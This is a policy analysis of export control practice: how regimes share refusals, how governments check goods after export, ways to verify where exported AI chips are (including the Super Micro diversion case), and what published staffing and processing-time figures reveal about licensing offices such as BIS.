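In one case, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group opened civilian nuclear trade with India in 2008, its participants agreed to report the transfers they approved. The group says they have done so at every regular meeting since. Commercial secrecy therefore need not prevent such reporting, at least for a single destination that members consider sensitive. An AI agreement meant to produce consistent licensing would need similar reports, because reports of refusals alone would not show when one government had approved something that another had refused.

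The evidence on how consistently governments apply shared rules is mixed at best. When the United States raised its computer limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, the Wassenaar threshold was still 28,000. American officials considered this consistent with the regime because the national threshold remained at 28,000 and the higher figure applied only under a license exception. Several other participants accused the United States of acting alone. Eight months later, the other Wassenaar members moved to the American figure, and the regime's threshold was raised to 190,000.

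GAO also found that governments with catch-all controls differed in what they had to prove about an exporter's knowledge. Some had to prove that the exporter knew for certain that its product would support a weapons program, while others only had to show that the exporter suspected it.

Differences of this kind persist even in the EU, where member states share the same law and have a binding duty to consult, as the Czech and Bulgarian catch-all rules and the separate national lists show. These are differences between the rules themselves. Outsiders cannot tell how often two offices applying the same rule to the same buyer disagree, because refusals are confidential and cannot be matched with approvals in other member states.

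Consultation can achieve little against a determined exporter. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to the Tarapur reactors in India. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* explains that the guidelines allowed such exports to a country without international safeguards on all its nuclear activities only in exceptional cases, when they were essential for the safe operation of existing facilities. Russia relied on this exception. At a special meeting the month before, 32 of the 34 members that gave a view had declared the shipment inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Several governments and the EU protested, but Russia did not adopt the other members' interpretation, and the fuel went to India.

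Tarapur was an unusually public case. Between 1998 and 2002, the United States sent at least 34 diplomatic notes to 11 other regime members, questioning whether their planned exports were consistent with their commitments. The State Department could not tell GAO how many of these exports went ahead. Some governments may well have changed their minds after a private warning, but nobody outside the regimes could see those successes.

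There is good evidence that regime members share lists, forms, meetings and questions, but much less that they reach the same decisions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group states that almost all refusals by its participants have concerned countries with nuclear programs outside international safeguards, which suggests that members broadly agree on the riskiest destinations. Members find it harder to agree about a buyer in Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates, where most sales are harmless but a few are not, and no regime has published data that would show whether they do.

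### Sharing refusals with Russia

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has created a problem that the notification rules were not written to handle. Russia still belongs to Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Wassenaar notices go to every participant. Suppose Germany refuses to license a sensitive machine tool for a dealer in Kyrgyzstan because it believes the dealer supplies Russian arms factories. Kyrgyzstan is outside Wassenaar, so the refusal is reportable. Germany's notice would give Moscow the dealer's name and the reason for the refusal, and the Russian buyers could switch to a dealer that Germany did not yet suspect.

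If the same machine tool were going directly to a factory in Russia, Germany would not have to report its refusal, because members must report only refusals of exports to non-participating states. Russia therefore receives information about its intermediaries, but members do not have to warn each other about buyers in Russia.

Governments can share refusals that concern Russia bilaterally, within the EU or in other groups without Russia. They may also be able to withhold a denial notice, since each government judges whether a refusal is relevant to the Wassenaar Arrangement's purposes. The public record does not show how often they do either. The Wassenaar chair reported that participants continued to exchange information on transfers and risks in 2024, and SIPRI found that the regimes still managed small list updates and technical discussions in 2025. Brockmann describes the regimes that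 include Russia as increasingly bogged down. None of these accounts gives the number of denial notices before and after 2022, so it is unclear whether governments now report less. They have an obvious reason to leave out the cases that concern Russia, which are the ones many of their partners would most want to know about.

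## Checking goods after they have left

A license for the glass-lined vessel would depend on the Vietnamese company's promise to keep it at its plant and make pesticides in it. Once the vessel has left, the licensing office can no longer stop the sale, and its country's police and customs officers have no powers in Vietnam. The office can still ask for documents, inspect the exporter's files and, if the Vietnamese government agrees, send someone to check on the vessel.

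### Documents, records and visits

The simplest document is a delivery certificate, in which the customs service of the buyer's country confirms that the goods arrived. It shows that the vessel entered Vietnam, but it would still be accurate if the company resold the vessel a week later.

A licensing office can demand the exporter's records because the exporter is subject to its law. American and EU rules require exporters to keep records for at least five years. Officials can compare the quantity on the license with the invoices, the carrier's tracking data and the log of the warehouse that received the goods. These records usually don't show where the goods went after the first buyer. American law also applies to foreign companies that resell controlled American goods. But Avellar and Grunewald warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that following goods through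 those companies' records may be impractical without formal cooperation from the companies' governments.

BIS posts export control officers at American embassies and consulates to check exported goods. On a visit, an officer can read the vessel's serial number, see what it is connected to and ask the plant manager what it produces. If the vessel were missing, or still in its crate two years after delivery, the company would have to explain why.

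An American official has no right to enter a Vietnamese factory, so a visit needs permission from the company and, in practice, from its government. Arranging permission also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. China's commerce ministry arranges American checks under a 2004 understanding and has sometimes delayed them for long periods. BIS responded in October 2022 with a new policy. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with the company harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. China then allowed some of the delayed visits, and BIS removed some companies from the Unverified List after checking them.

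### How many checks BIS makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It made 54 of them before shipment and 1,786 afterwards. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88 percent of all the checks.

In calendar 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 license applications, so it made about one check for every 17 applications. This ratio is only a rough guide. The checks are counted by fiscal year, which began three months before the calendar year, and a check in 2025 may have concerned a license from 2023. Some applications ended without a license, while a single license can cover many shipments. BIS can also check goods that did not need a license. Because BIS chooses buyers that look risky, its checks probably deter more diversion than the same number of random visits would, but they are weak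 evidence of how common diversion is. BIS gives the totals but not the number of checks that found a problem.

The 54 checks before shipment amount to fewer than two for every thousand applications, so licensing officers almost always decide without anyone having visited the buyer for that application.

### Germany and Japan

Germany obtains consent to inspections in advance, but only for small arms sold to governments outside the EU, NATO and a few similar countries. Under a policy adopted in 2015, these buyers must agree in writing that German officials may inspect the weapons later. The first inspection took place in India in 2017. A buyer that refuses an inspection breaks this agreement and can expect to get no more weapons. For dual-use goods, Germany relies mainly on the end-use certificate that the buyer signs.

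Japan relies on promises that last as long as the buyer owns the product. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (2024) tells foreign owners of certain machine tools that their assurances are commitments to Japan's trade ministry and remain in force until they sell or scrap the machine. An owner that wants to export the machine must first consult the supplier. According to the association's *For local subsidiaries and trading firms* (2024), the Japanese exporter may then ask its local partners to find out where the machine is going and what the new user wants it for. An owner that breaks the assurances may lose service for its other machines too. The manufacturer thus helps with the checking, and an owner that needs spare parts has good reason to cooperate.

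### Machine tools that stop when someone moves them

Some manufacturers also build a check into their machines. A precise lathe or milling machine can make weapons parts for decades, and a used one is easy to sell. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reports that the American branch of Mazak, a Japanese manufacturer, began installing relocation detectors on all its new machines. If someone moves the machine, it will not restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak.

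DMG MORI, another large manufacturer, fits all its machines with GPS-based devices that detect relocation. It wants to prevent military use after an unauthorized sale or a bankruptcy, when a liquidator may sell machines to buyers the manufacturer has never vetted. According to the label reproduced in the association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), strong vibration can also stop a machine.

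The manufacturers seem to have introduced these devices on their own initiative. Mazak presented its detectors as a way to keep machines from countries and businesses that could not legally buy them, and no American or Japanese rule appears to require such devices. There are no published figures on how many diverted machines they have stopped, how often owners have defeated them or how long honest owners wait for a code. The devices show that an industry can sell expensive equipment with such a control built in. But they detect movement, so they would not react if a weapons program bought the whole factory and left the machines where they were.

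### The Super Micro case

AI servers are easier to divert than machine tools, because a buyer can repack and resell them in bulk. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, to China. The servers contained Nvidia chips that need a license for export to China. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, names the men as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

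The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use and sent them on to customers in China. The often-quoted $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone were worth at least $510 million.

According to the indictment, the defendants also prepared for inspections. When Super Micro audited the intermediary in August 2025, it allegedly found thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that were already in China. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer.

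The case has not gone to trial. On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and that Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an internal investigation found no evidence that the company's current senior managers knew of the scheme.

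If the allegations are true, the scheme exploited the evidence that licensing offices rely on most. The buyer's statement was false, the documents matched it, and a visitor who counted boxes and read labels might have found nothing wrong. The August audit also took place about three months after the $510 million in shipments. Inspections still made the scheme harder to carry out, since the defendants needed replicas, a warehouse and accomplices to pass them.

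### Ten ways to check an exported chip

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that controls on AI chips depend on governments being able to verify, after the sale, who is using the chips and for what, but do not provide a way to do it. Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. The ten they describe check where the chips are, who has them or what the user does with them.

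| Method | How it works | Who would run it | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Follow a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low |
| On-site inspection | Compare serial numbers in the data center with those reported to BIS | BIS or auditor | High |
| Remote video inspection | Watch the chips through fixed cameras | BIS or auditor | Medium |
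| Directed video walkthrough | Tell staff where to carry a camera and what to show | BIS or auditor | Medium |
| Random return request | Have the owner send a particular chip to a US embassy or similar office, for example within 24 to 48 hours | BIS or auditor | High |
| Delay-based location check | Time the chip's reply to a server in a known place | Chip manufacturers run the servers, exporters or users start the check | High |
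| Enhanced customer checks | Identify the buyer's owners and directors and screen them against government lists | Exporter or auditor | Medium |
| Audit of customer checks | Compare reports on customers with licenses and shipping records | Auditor and BIS | Medium |
| Line-of-business comparison | Compare the stated use with the buyer's public records | Auditor | Low |
| Computing audit | Add up the computing that a cloud company supplies to each customer | Cloud company, reporting to BIS or an auditor | Medium |

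The ratings are the researchers' judgment and do not come from tests. A "high" rating means that even a well-funded buyer with links to a state would find the method difficult to evade. BIS would accredit private firms as auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

On-site inspections have a high rating despite the alleged replicas. Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors confirm the identity of the people they meet, look for altered labels and make sure the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and have it identify itself with a cryptographic key stored inside it, which a replica cannot do. Inspectors also need a reliable record of which chips should be there. BIS knows what exporters have shipped to a buyer over the years, but its general recordkeeping rules do not require an inventory of what remains on site.

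Inspecting by video avoids travel, but a dishonest company could replace the live feed with AI-generated footage. Auditors would therefore ask staff to do something unexpected during the session, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

A return request requires the owner to bring the chip to an inspector by a short deadline, which makes it hard to fetch one from another country. The burden on data centers should be small, because they already replace faulty chips. One study found a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year among 1,056 Nvidia chips. But BIS would need a registry of who owns each chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

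The delay-based method relies on the speed of light, which limits a signal in optical fiber to about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because the round trip would take 26 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the think tank where Grunewald works, concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

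A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, since a busy network or an indirect route can also cause it. Unusually fast private connections can distort the estimate too, and an adversary that controlled one of the servers could falsify the result. The method also works only once the chips are installed and connected to a network. In the Super Micro case, the servers were supposedly in storage, so a lack of replies would have looked normal unless a rule had required them to report by a set date. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities secretly put tracking devices in some shipments at high risk of diversion, which partly fills this gap.

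Checks on the buyer can fail in other ways. Screening services miss hidden owners when their data are incomplete or old. An audit of customer checks depends partly on exporters admitting that a customer is large enough to require a check. A front company can also choose a line of business that would explain a large order.

A chip's location does not show how it is being used, and the methods for checking use are the least developed. A computing audit estimates total operations by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. For example, 1,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent for 30 days, perform about 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. If the cloud company can only guess the 40 percent, any error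 in the guess changes the total proportionally. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies, so those companies would have to share information to work out the total.

Ansari reports that software has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Chips that count their own operations in a tamper-resistant way would give better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that developing these chips would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely enough would take another four years.

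### Making location checks compulsory

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, ranks the methods differently. It favors a central system of delay-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It considers this more robust than video or asking owners to mail in chips, although Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in requests as highly effective. The report would also have an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers, because a chip manufacturer would have a conflict of interest. This seems safer, since a manufacturer could lose sales by reporting its own customers. CSET expects location checks to produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

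The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and in November members of Congress were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defense bill. The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips. The department could choose delay-based checks or "periodic" audits at the buyer's site, among other options. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. The objection is sound, because a buyer that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

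The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association but is developing its own location software. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia representatives saying that the company could of course track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Researchers have already built a basic version of the tracking for Nvidia's H100 chip, so the main uncertainty is how well the method resists cheating.

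In 2025 Foster told Reuters of plans for a bill that would also keep unlicensed chips from starting up, much as Mazak's machines will not restart after a move. The Chip Security Act does not require this. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a first version based on location checks, software authentication and a duty for exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. A diverted chip could therefore reveal its location and keep working. An off switch would be a stronger control, but foreign buyers would have to trust an American company or agency not to use it against them. Mazak expected some customers to be reluctant to accept even a lock on a machine tool.

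## Judging whether an office has the capacity for its work

Location checks on AI chips would give BIS more alerts to read and more buyers to visit. Whether an office can take on such work depends on how busy its staff already are and what they know. Outsiders have to judge this from published figures on staffing, technical skill, speed, backlog, legal powers, outreach to exporters and enforcement, and any of these figures can mislead.

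### What the figures can hide

A staff total means little without the amount of work, and both figures depend on what an office counts. The staff total may include people who write regulations or negotiate with other governments and never see an application. In the workload figure, a license to send back a repaired pump counts the same as one for a production line. Technical skill is even harder to measure. If an engineer with 15 years' experience of chipmaking equipment leaves and two graduates join, the staff total rises even though the office may have lost expertise.

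Average processing time usually covers only finished applications. Suppose an office receives 100 applications, decides 90 of them in 30 days each and leaves the ten hardest undecided for a year. During that year it can report an average of 30 days. When it decides the other ten, its average rises, even though it is clearing its backlog. Judging an office's capacity therefore also requires the size of its backlog and, preferably, the age of its oldest cases.

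Outreach figures are ambiguous too. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries from exporters in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. More companies may have learned whom to ask, or more may have wanted to know what had happened to their applications. Britain's export control helpline received about 27,500 emails and 2,600 calls in 2025, and a separate support service for the new licensing software received another 12,600 inquiries, some of which must have been about the software itself.

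A single large case can account for most of a year's enforcement penalties. BIS imposed $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025, compared with $10 million in 2024, but $95 million came from one settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software. Indictments rose from 112 to 162, which is better evidence of a general increase. However, a rise in cases can result from more violations as well as better detection. The European Commission reports that infringements recorded by EU member states rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, but the count alone does not show which explanation is right.

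An office's legal powers are the easiest thing to check, because anyone can read the law. But an office with the power to inspect a company's records might not have the staff to do it.

### More applications for the same number of positions

BIS processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, an increase of 53 percent. According to GAO, Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles licensing, had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. Applications per position therefore rose from about 114 to about 174.

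This comparison is rough because the last staffing figure is a year later than the last figure for applications. Export Administration also writes rules and works with foreign governments, so each licensing officer handled more than 174 applications. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the 585 positions in BIS as a whole were also vacant.

Requests for a formal classification, however, fell from 5,577 to 3,700, and questions about which agency controls an item fell from 1,203 to 191. Adding these to license applications and questions about whether a sale needs a license gives an increase of 34 percent instead of 53 percent. But this total counts every task equally, and an engineer may need longer to classify a new product than an officer needs to approve a routine sale. GAO made the same objection to BIS's workload figures, which do not show how long each task takes or how many people it requires.

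BIS's budget gives a much more favorable impression of its capacity than its staffing by office does. The budget grew by $97 million between fiscal 2013 and 2024, roughly doubling in nominal terms and rising 52 percent after inflation. BIS gained 182 positions, but 104 went to a new office that protects American communications and technology supply chains from foreign adversaries, 76 went to Export Enforcement, and one went to Export Administration.

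BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016. The plan estimated how long each activity took and was meant to guide budgets for fiscal 2018 to 2022. GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal 2017, and BIS could not say whether anyone had used it since, because the employees who had worked on it had left. BIS wrote another assessment in March 2024 but did not give GAO the model behind its numbers. BIS officials said unstable funding discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next annual budget request. Without longer forecasts, BIS cannot show how many more officers a new duty would require. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to make a long-term plan.

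### Sixty-two days or six months

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023, 60 days in calendar 2024 and 62 days in calendar 2025. It became slower even though it processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2023. In its annual report, BIS describes the work as expeditious, pointing out that 62 days is well under the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews late in the year.

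The average rose from 38 to 60 days under the Biden administration, before the shutdown, so the shutdown cannot explain that increase, though it may explain why the average did not improve in 2025. Critics who compare 2025 only with 2023 therefore blame the present leadership for a delay that had mostly appeared before it took over.

Exporters report much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* presents a survey of American technology companies conducted from January to March 2026. Of those that answered the question, 56 percent reported average review times of more than 180 days, and a third reported 300 days or more. Only 22 percent reported averages within the 90-day limit. More than three-quarters said reviews had become longer over the past year.

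Both sets of figures can be correct. BIS averages over applications, while the survey counts companies, so a firm with five difficult cases counts as much as one with 500 easy ones. If BIS decided 90 percent of its applications in 45 days and the rest in 215, its average would be 62 days, but a company whose applications all fell in the slower group would correctly report an average of about seven months. BIS's figure also covers only the applications it has processed, so a case still pending after a year does not affect it. Companies may also count all the time between applying and getting an answer, including periods when the legal time limit is paused.

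The survey has serious limits, most of which CSIS states itself. It has 31 substantive responses. About two-thirds of the companies are in the semiconductor industry, and nearly all have more than 500 employees. Three trade associations that want faster licensing distributed the questions, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply. The survey is good evidence that some large technology exporters wait far longer than the official average, but weak evidence of how common this is among all exporters.

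China accounts for some of the difference. The 20 companies that named China as a main market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 days for seven others. Several respondents believed that BIS was holding finished China applications until its leaders decided on a policy. Even 135 days is more than twice the official average, so either the delay extends beyond China or those seven companies are unusual.

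Another set of industry figures is closer to the official one. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story on the transport news site TTNews, cites data that the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members. Licenses for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. An unnamed person familiar with BIS replied that such exports need a license only if the chip could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, the 76-day average does not cover routine sales to allies.

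The US-China Business Council's survey also covered unfinished cases. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that two-thirds of the companies that answered in July 2026 had applications pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. This survey also had 31 respondents with an interest in the outcome, and some of them may have answered CSIS too. Still, it measures the pending cases that BIS's average leaves out, and counting methods cannot easily explain an application that has been pending for two years.

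Respondents to both surveys also found BIS hard to reach. In the CSIS survey, 38 percent called it somewhat or very unresponsive, and several firms had hired lawyers with personal connections to BIS officials to find out where their applications stood. Zheng reports that BIS has cut most meetings of the technical committees through which companies used to advise it, which were an inexpensive source of expertise. An office that drops such meetings may not learn that a new rule describes the wrong product, as the intrusion software rule did.

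### Departures, a letter and a bill

BIS has also lost many staff. According to TTNews, nearly a fifth of the 218 employees of Export Administration had left by the spring of 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Ten of the 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, and nine of the senior officials who left had been at BIS for at least ten years. BIS as a whole had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024.

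If BIS had replaced none of the people who left Export Administration, about 175 staff would have remained. The 30,500 applications of 2025 would then have come to about 174 per person, the same as in 2023. The workload per person may therefore not have fallen even though applications did, and the staff had less experience.

The person familiar with BIS disputed parts of this account, saying that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked, and that BIS processed fewer licenses in 2025 partly because companies submitted 15 percent fewer applications than in 2024. BIS also planned to hire 100 more people by July 2026. Its budget rose by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement, so the imbalance GAO described has probably grown.

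Hiring more officers would not fix every delay. Early in 2025, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted months. People familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license and had a computer system for doing so. BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day. If many of them have to wait for Kessler, additional officers will only increase the number awaiting his approval. The anonymous defender of BIS acknowledged tighter control but denied that it had caused a backlog. We can't tell from the published figures who is right, because they do not separate the time an officer spends on an application from the time it waits for approval.

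Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked BIS in July 2026 for some of the missing numbers. Her letter says that the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, but that figure is for the whole department, not BIS alone. Her questions are more useful than her accusations. She asked how many people had left BIS, how many applications it had received and processed, whether the committees that settle disputes still met regularly, and whether BIS still sent representatives to the Wassenaar Arrangement and the other regimes. An office can keep its processing time down for a while by skipping regime meetings, but it loses influence over the lists. TTNews reports that the BIS office for working with allies on export controls had no staff left.

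A bill in the House of Representatives would make BIS publish better figures for Congress. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced H.R. 8289, U.S. Congress' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), in April. As introduced, it sets a goal that BIS "should" decide within 90 days of an application. After 120 days, BIS would have to tell the exporter why it had not decided. BIS would also have to send quarterly reports to two congressional committees, giving the average and median processing times for each country and each list entry, from when the exporter first applies to when it hears the decision. BIS would have to report how many applications were on hold and how many had been pending for 90 days or more, with the reasons.

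These reports would answer most of the questions the surveys raise. A median of 30 days alongside an average of 62 would confirm that a minority of very slow cases was raising the average, and the figures by country would show whether those cases were mostly for China. The bill would also have GAO audit the licensing process. It would not provide more officers, although it would require officers with relevant expertise to play an "essential role" in every review.

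### Britain's staff and its two clocks

A staffing figure depends heavily on whom it counts, as Britain's example shows. In March 2024 Nusrat Ghani, then a trade minister, told Parliament that the equivalent of 48.61 full-time officials in the trade department processed export license applications. Of these, 26.5 worked in the Licensing Unit, 19.61 in the Technical Assessment Unit and 2.5 in enforcement. Two years earlier, the Department for International Trade had counted 91 of its civil servants in the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), including people with other tasks.

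Britain receives about 15,000 standard applications a year (14,849 in 2025). That is roughly 310 for each of the 48.61 officials, or 165 for each of the 91. BIS has 174 per position, so British officials carry a much heavier load by the first measure and a slightly lighter one by the second. The second is the fairer comparison because the 91, like the American figure, include staff who do not license. Neither country's figure counts the people in other departments who advise on applications, and in Britain the foreign and defense ministries do much of the assessment.

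The British unit still missed its target of completing 70 percent of standard applications within 20 working days in the first quarter of 2026. It completed 66 percent on its new computer system, LITE, and 55 percent on the old one, SPIRE, according to the Export Control Joint Unit. It fell further short of its other target, 99 percent within 60 working days, completing 92 percent on LITE and 78 percent on SPIRE. The UK Government acknowledges that the unit has met the 60-day target only in 2014 and 2016 since introducing it in 2013. Missing that target is therefore weak evidence that a particular year was bad.

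The two systems also measure time differently. SPIRE counts working days from the exporter's submission to the decision, while LITE restarts the count at the exporter's most recent amendment. If a company applies on March 1, corrects its application on April 1 and gets a license on April 15, LITE records about two weeks, although the company has waited more than six. Restarting the count is arguably fair, since the amendment may be the company's own fault, but it makes LITE look faster than SPIRE would on the same case.

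The move from SPIRE to LITE also affected the figures for processing times. In 2025 exporters submitted most routine applications through LITE, which left a larger share of difficult ones on SPIRE. The office completed 72 percent of SPIRE applications within 60 working days, down from 84 percent. Part of that fall came from the change in the mix of cases, so the figure alone makes the office look slower than it was.

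The unit also faced real difficulties, which the UK Government attributes to more complex applications, sanctions on Russia, conflict in the Middle East and running two systems at once. Officers had to help software developers while processing licenses. The unit has since begun assessing some similar complex applications in batches, introduced a faster procedure for simple refusals and started testing a tool that sorts cases automatically. The median time for an appeal fell from 106 days in 2024 to 36 in 2025, after more staff began working on them.

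The median British application on LITE took 19 working days in 2025. The American average of 62 days is about 44 working days. Britain's office is probably faster, but by less than the difference of about 25 working days, because long cases raise an average far more than a median.

### Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and smaller states

EU member states issued 18,549 individual licenses for dual-use exports in 2024, 14 percent of the roughly 133,000 authorizations and notifications that the European Commission counted. Exporters used general licenses far more often. The Commission reports that the number of staff administering and enforcing the rules was stable compared with 2023, but that total covers 27 countries, and any one of them could have lost staff.

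Germany has relied on general licenses to speed up export licensing. WorldECR (2025) quotes a state secretary in the economics ministry as saying that processing times and the number of open applications had "fallen significantly" after three packages of measures between September 2023 and March 2024. A fifth package came into force on February 1, 2026. The law firm Luther explains that it widened general licenses, including two for dual-use goods, so that the licensing office BAFA could concentrate on complex and critical exports.

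German figures for arms exports show how this changes the statistics. According to the federal government's annual report, the *Rüstungsexportbericht 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the value of individual licenses fell by about a third, from 12.83 billion euros in 2024 to 8.57 billion in 2025. The total including exports under general licenses hardly changed, at 13.4 and 13.3 billion. An analyst who looked only at individual licenses would wrongly conclude that Germany's arms exports had fallen just as sharply.

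Companies still complain about delays at BAFA. Stiftung Familienunternehmen und Politik's *Exportkontrolle durch Paradigmenwechsel beschleunigen* (2025), a family business lobby's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, says that overlong procedures threaten the competitiveness of the lobby's members. It adds that procedures for dual-use goods in particular became much longer for a time and that companies paid contractual penalties as a result. The lobby wants easier rules and the ministry wants credit for its reforms, but their accounts are compatible if processing times first rose and then fell, though "significantly" is hard to check without a number.

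In the Netherlands, the foreign ministry sets licensing policy and a specialized customs office issues the licenses, normally aiming to decide within eight weeks. The number of applications is a particularly poor measure of the office's work, because a single license for one of ASML's lithography machines can cover equipment worth tens of millions of euros and involve a dispute between the United States and China. For such cases, the office needs a few people who understand chip production and have access to ministers more than it needs a large staff trained on ordinary goods such as industrial pumps.

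Japan's trade ministry has a standard processing period of 90 days, the same as the American limit. It reduces the number of applications by giving bulk licenses to companies that maintain approved internal control programs. Much of the country's capacity is therefore in exporters' compliance departments, which a count of government officials would not include. Japan built up this system after 1987, when it became known that Toshiba Machine had illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

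Small states have a different problem, because they may rely on very few specialists. Estonia, a country of 1.4 million people, decides applications in a Strategic Goods Commission, where the foreign ministry sits with defense, customs, police and security officials. The commission gives Estonia access to more knowledge than its foreign ministry could hire. But if only one official understands machine tools, the country can lose all its expertise in them when that person resigns or is ill for a long time. Norway, which is outside the EU, told the European Commission in February 2024 that it planned to put analysis, licensing and enforcement in a single new agency.

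EU membership helps small offices because they can use a common list, search other states' refusals and consult shared groups of technical experts. It also takes up their time. The EU's coordination group for dual-use controls met eight times in 2024, in addition to the meetings of the regimes. Sending someone to every meeting is easy for Germany but a strain for an office with three people. An AI agreement with its own committees and reporting duties would put the same strain on small members, even those committed to it.

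### Judging countries outside the regimes

Most countries belong to none of the four export control regimes, but Resolution 1540 requires every state to have "appropriate effective" controls on exports, transit, transshipment and reexport of items related to weapons of mass destruction. The Security Council did not define "appropriate" or "effective", and it did not oblige states to adopt the regimes' lists.

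A committee of the Security Council's members oversees the resolution with the help of a small group of experts. Nearly all states have sent the committee at least one report on their laws and measures. The experts use these reports and other public information to fill in a standard table, called a matrix, for each country. Its several hundred boxes record, for example, whether the country has a licensing authority, a control list and penalties for illegal exports.

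The matrices are good for finding missing laws but poor for judging offices, because a country gets the same mark for a licensing authority with 200 employees as for one with a single official and no applications. The committee describes them as a tool for helping states carry out the resolution and does not use them to measure compliance. Some reports are also many years old. The committee cannot inspect an office or make a government answer its questions, so a country that passes a law and never applies it can look much like one that applies it.

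The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, has published the Peddling Peril Index about every two years since 2018. The index ranks 200 countries and territories by points under five headings: international commitments, legislation, the ability to monitor and detect sensitive trade, the ability to prevent the financing of weapons programs, and enforcement. Financing and enforcement carry the most weight, so a country cannot reach the top just by signing treaties and passing laws.

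The index is the most systematic comparison of its kind, and it can show a government where it is behind its neighbors. Its main weakness is that it relies on public information, so a country that publishes its licensing statistics and prosecutions can earn points that an equally strict but secretive one cannot. The financing score also depends partly on bank supervision, which another agency usually handles, so a licensing office can gain or lose from work it does not do. The weights are a matter of judgment, and different ones would change the ranking.

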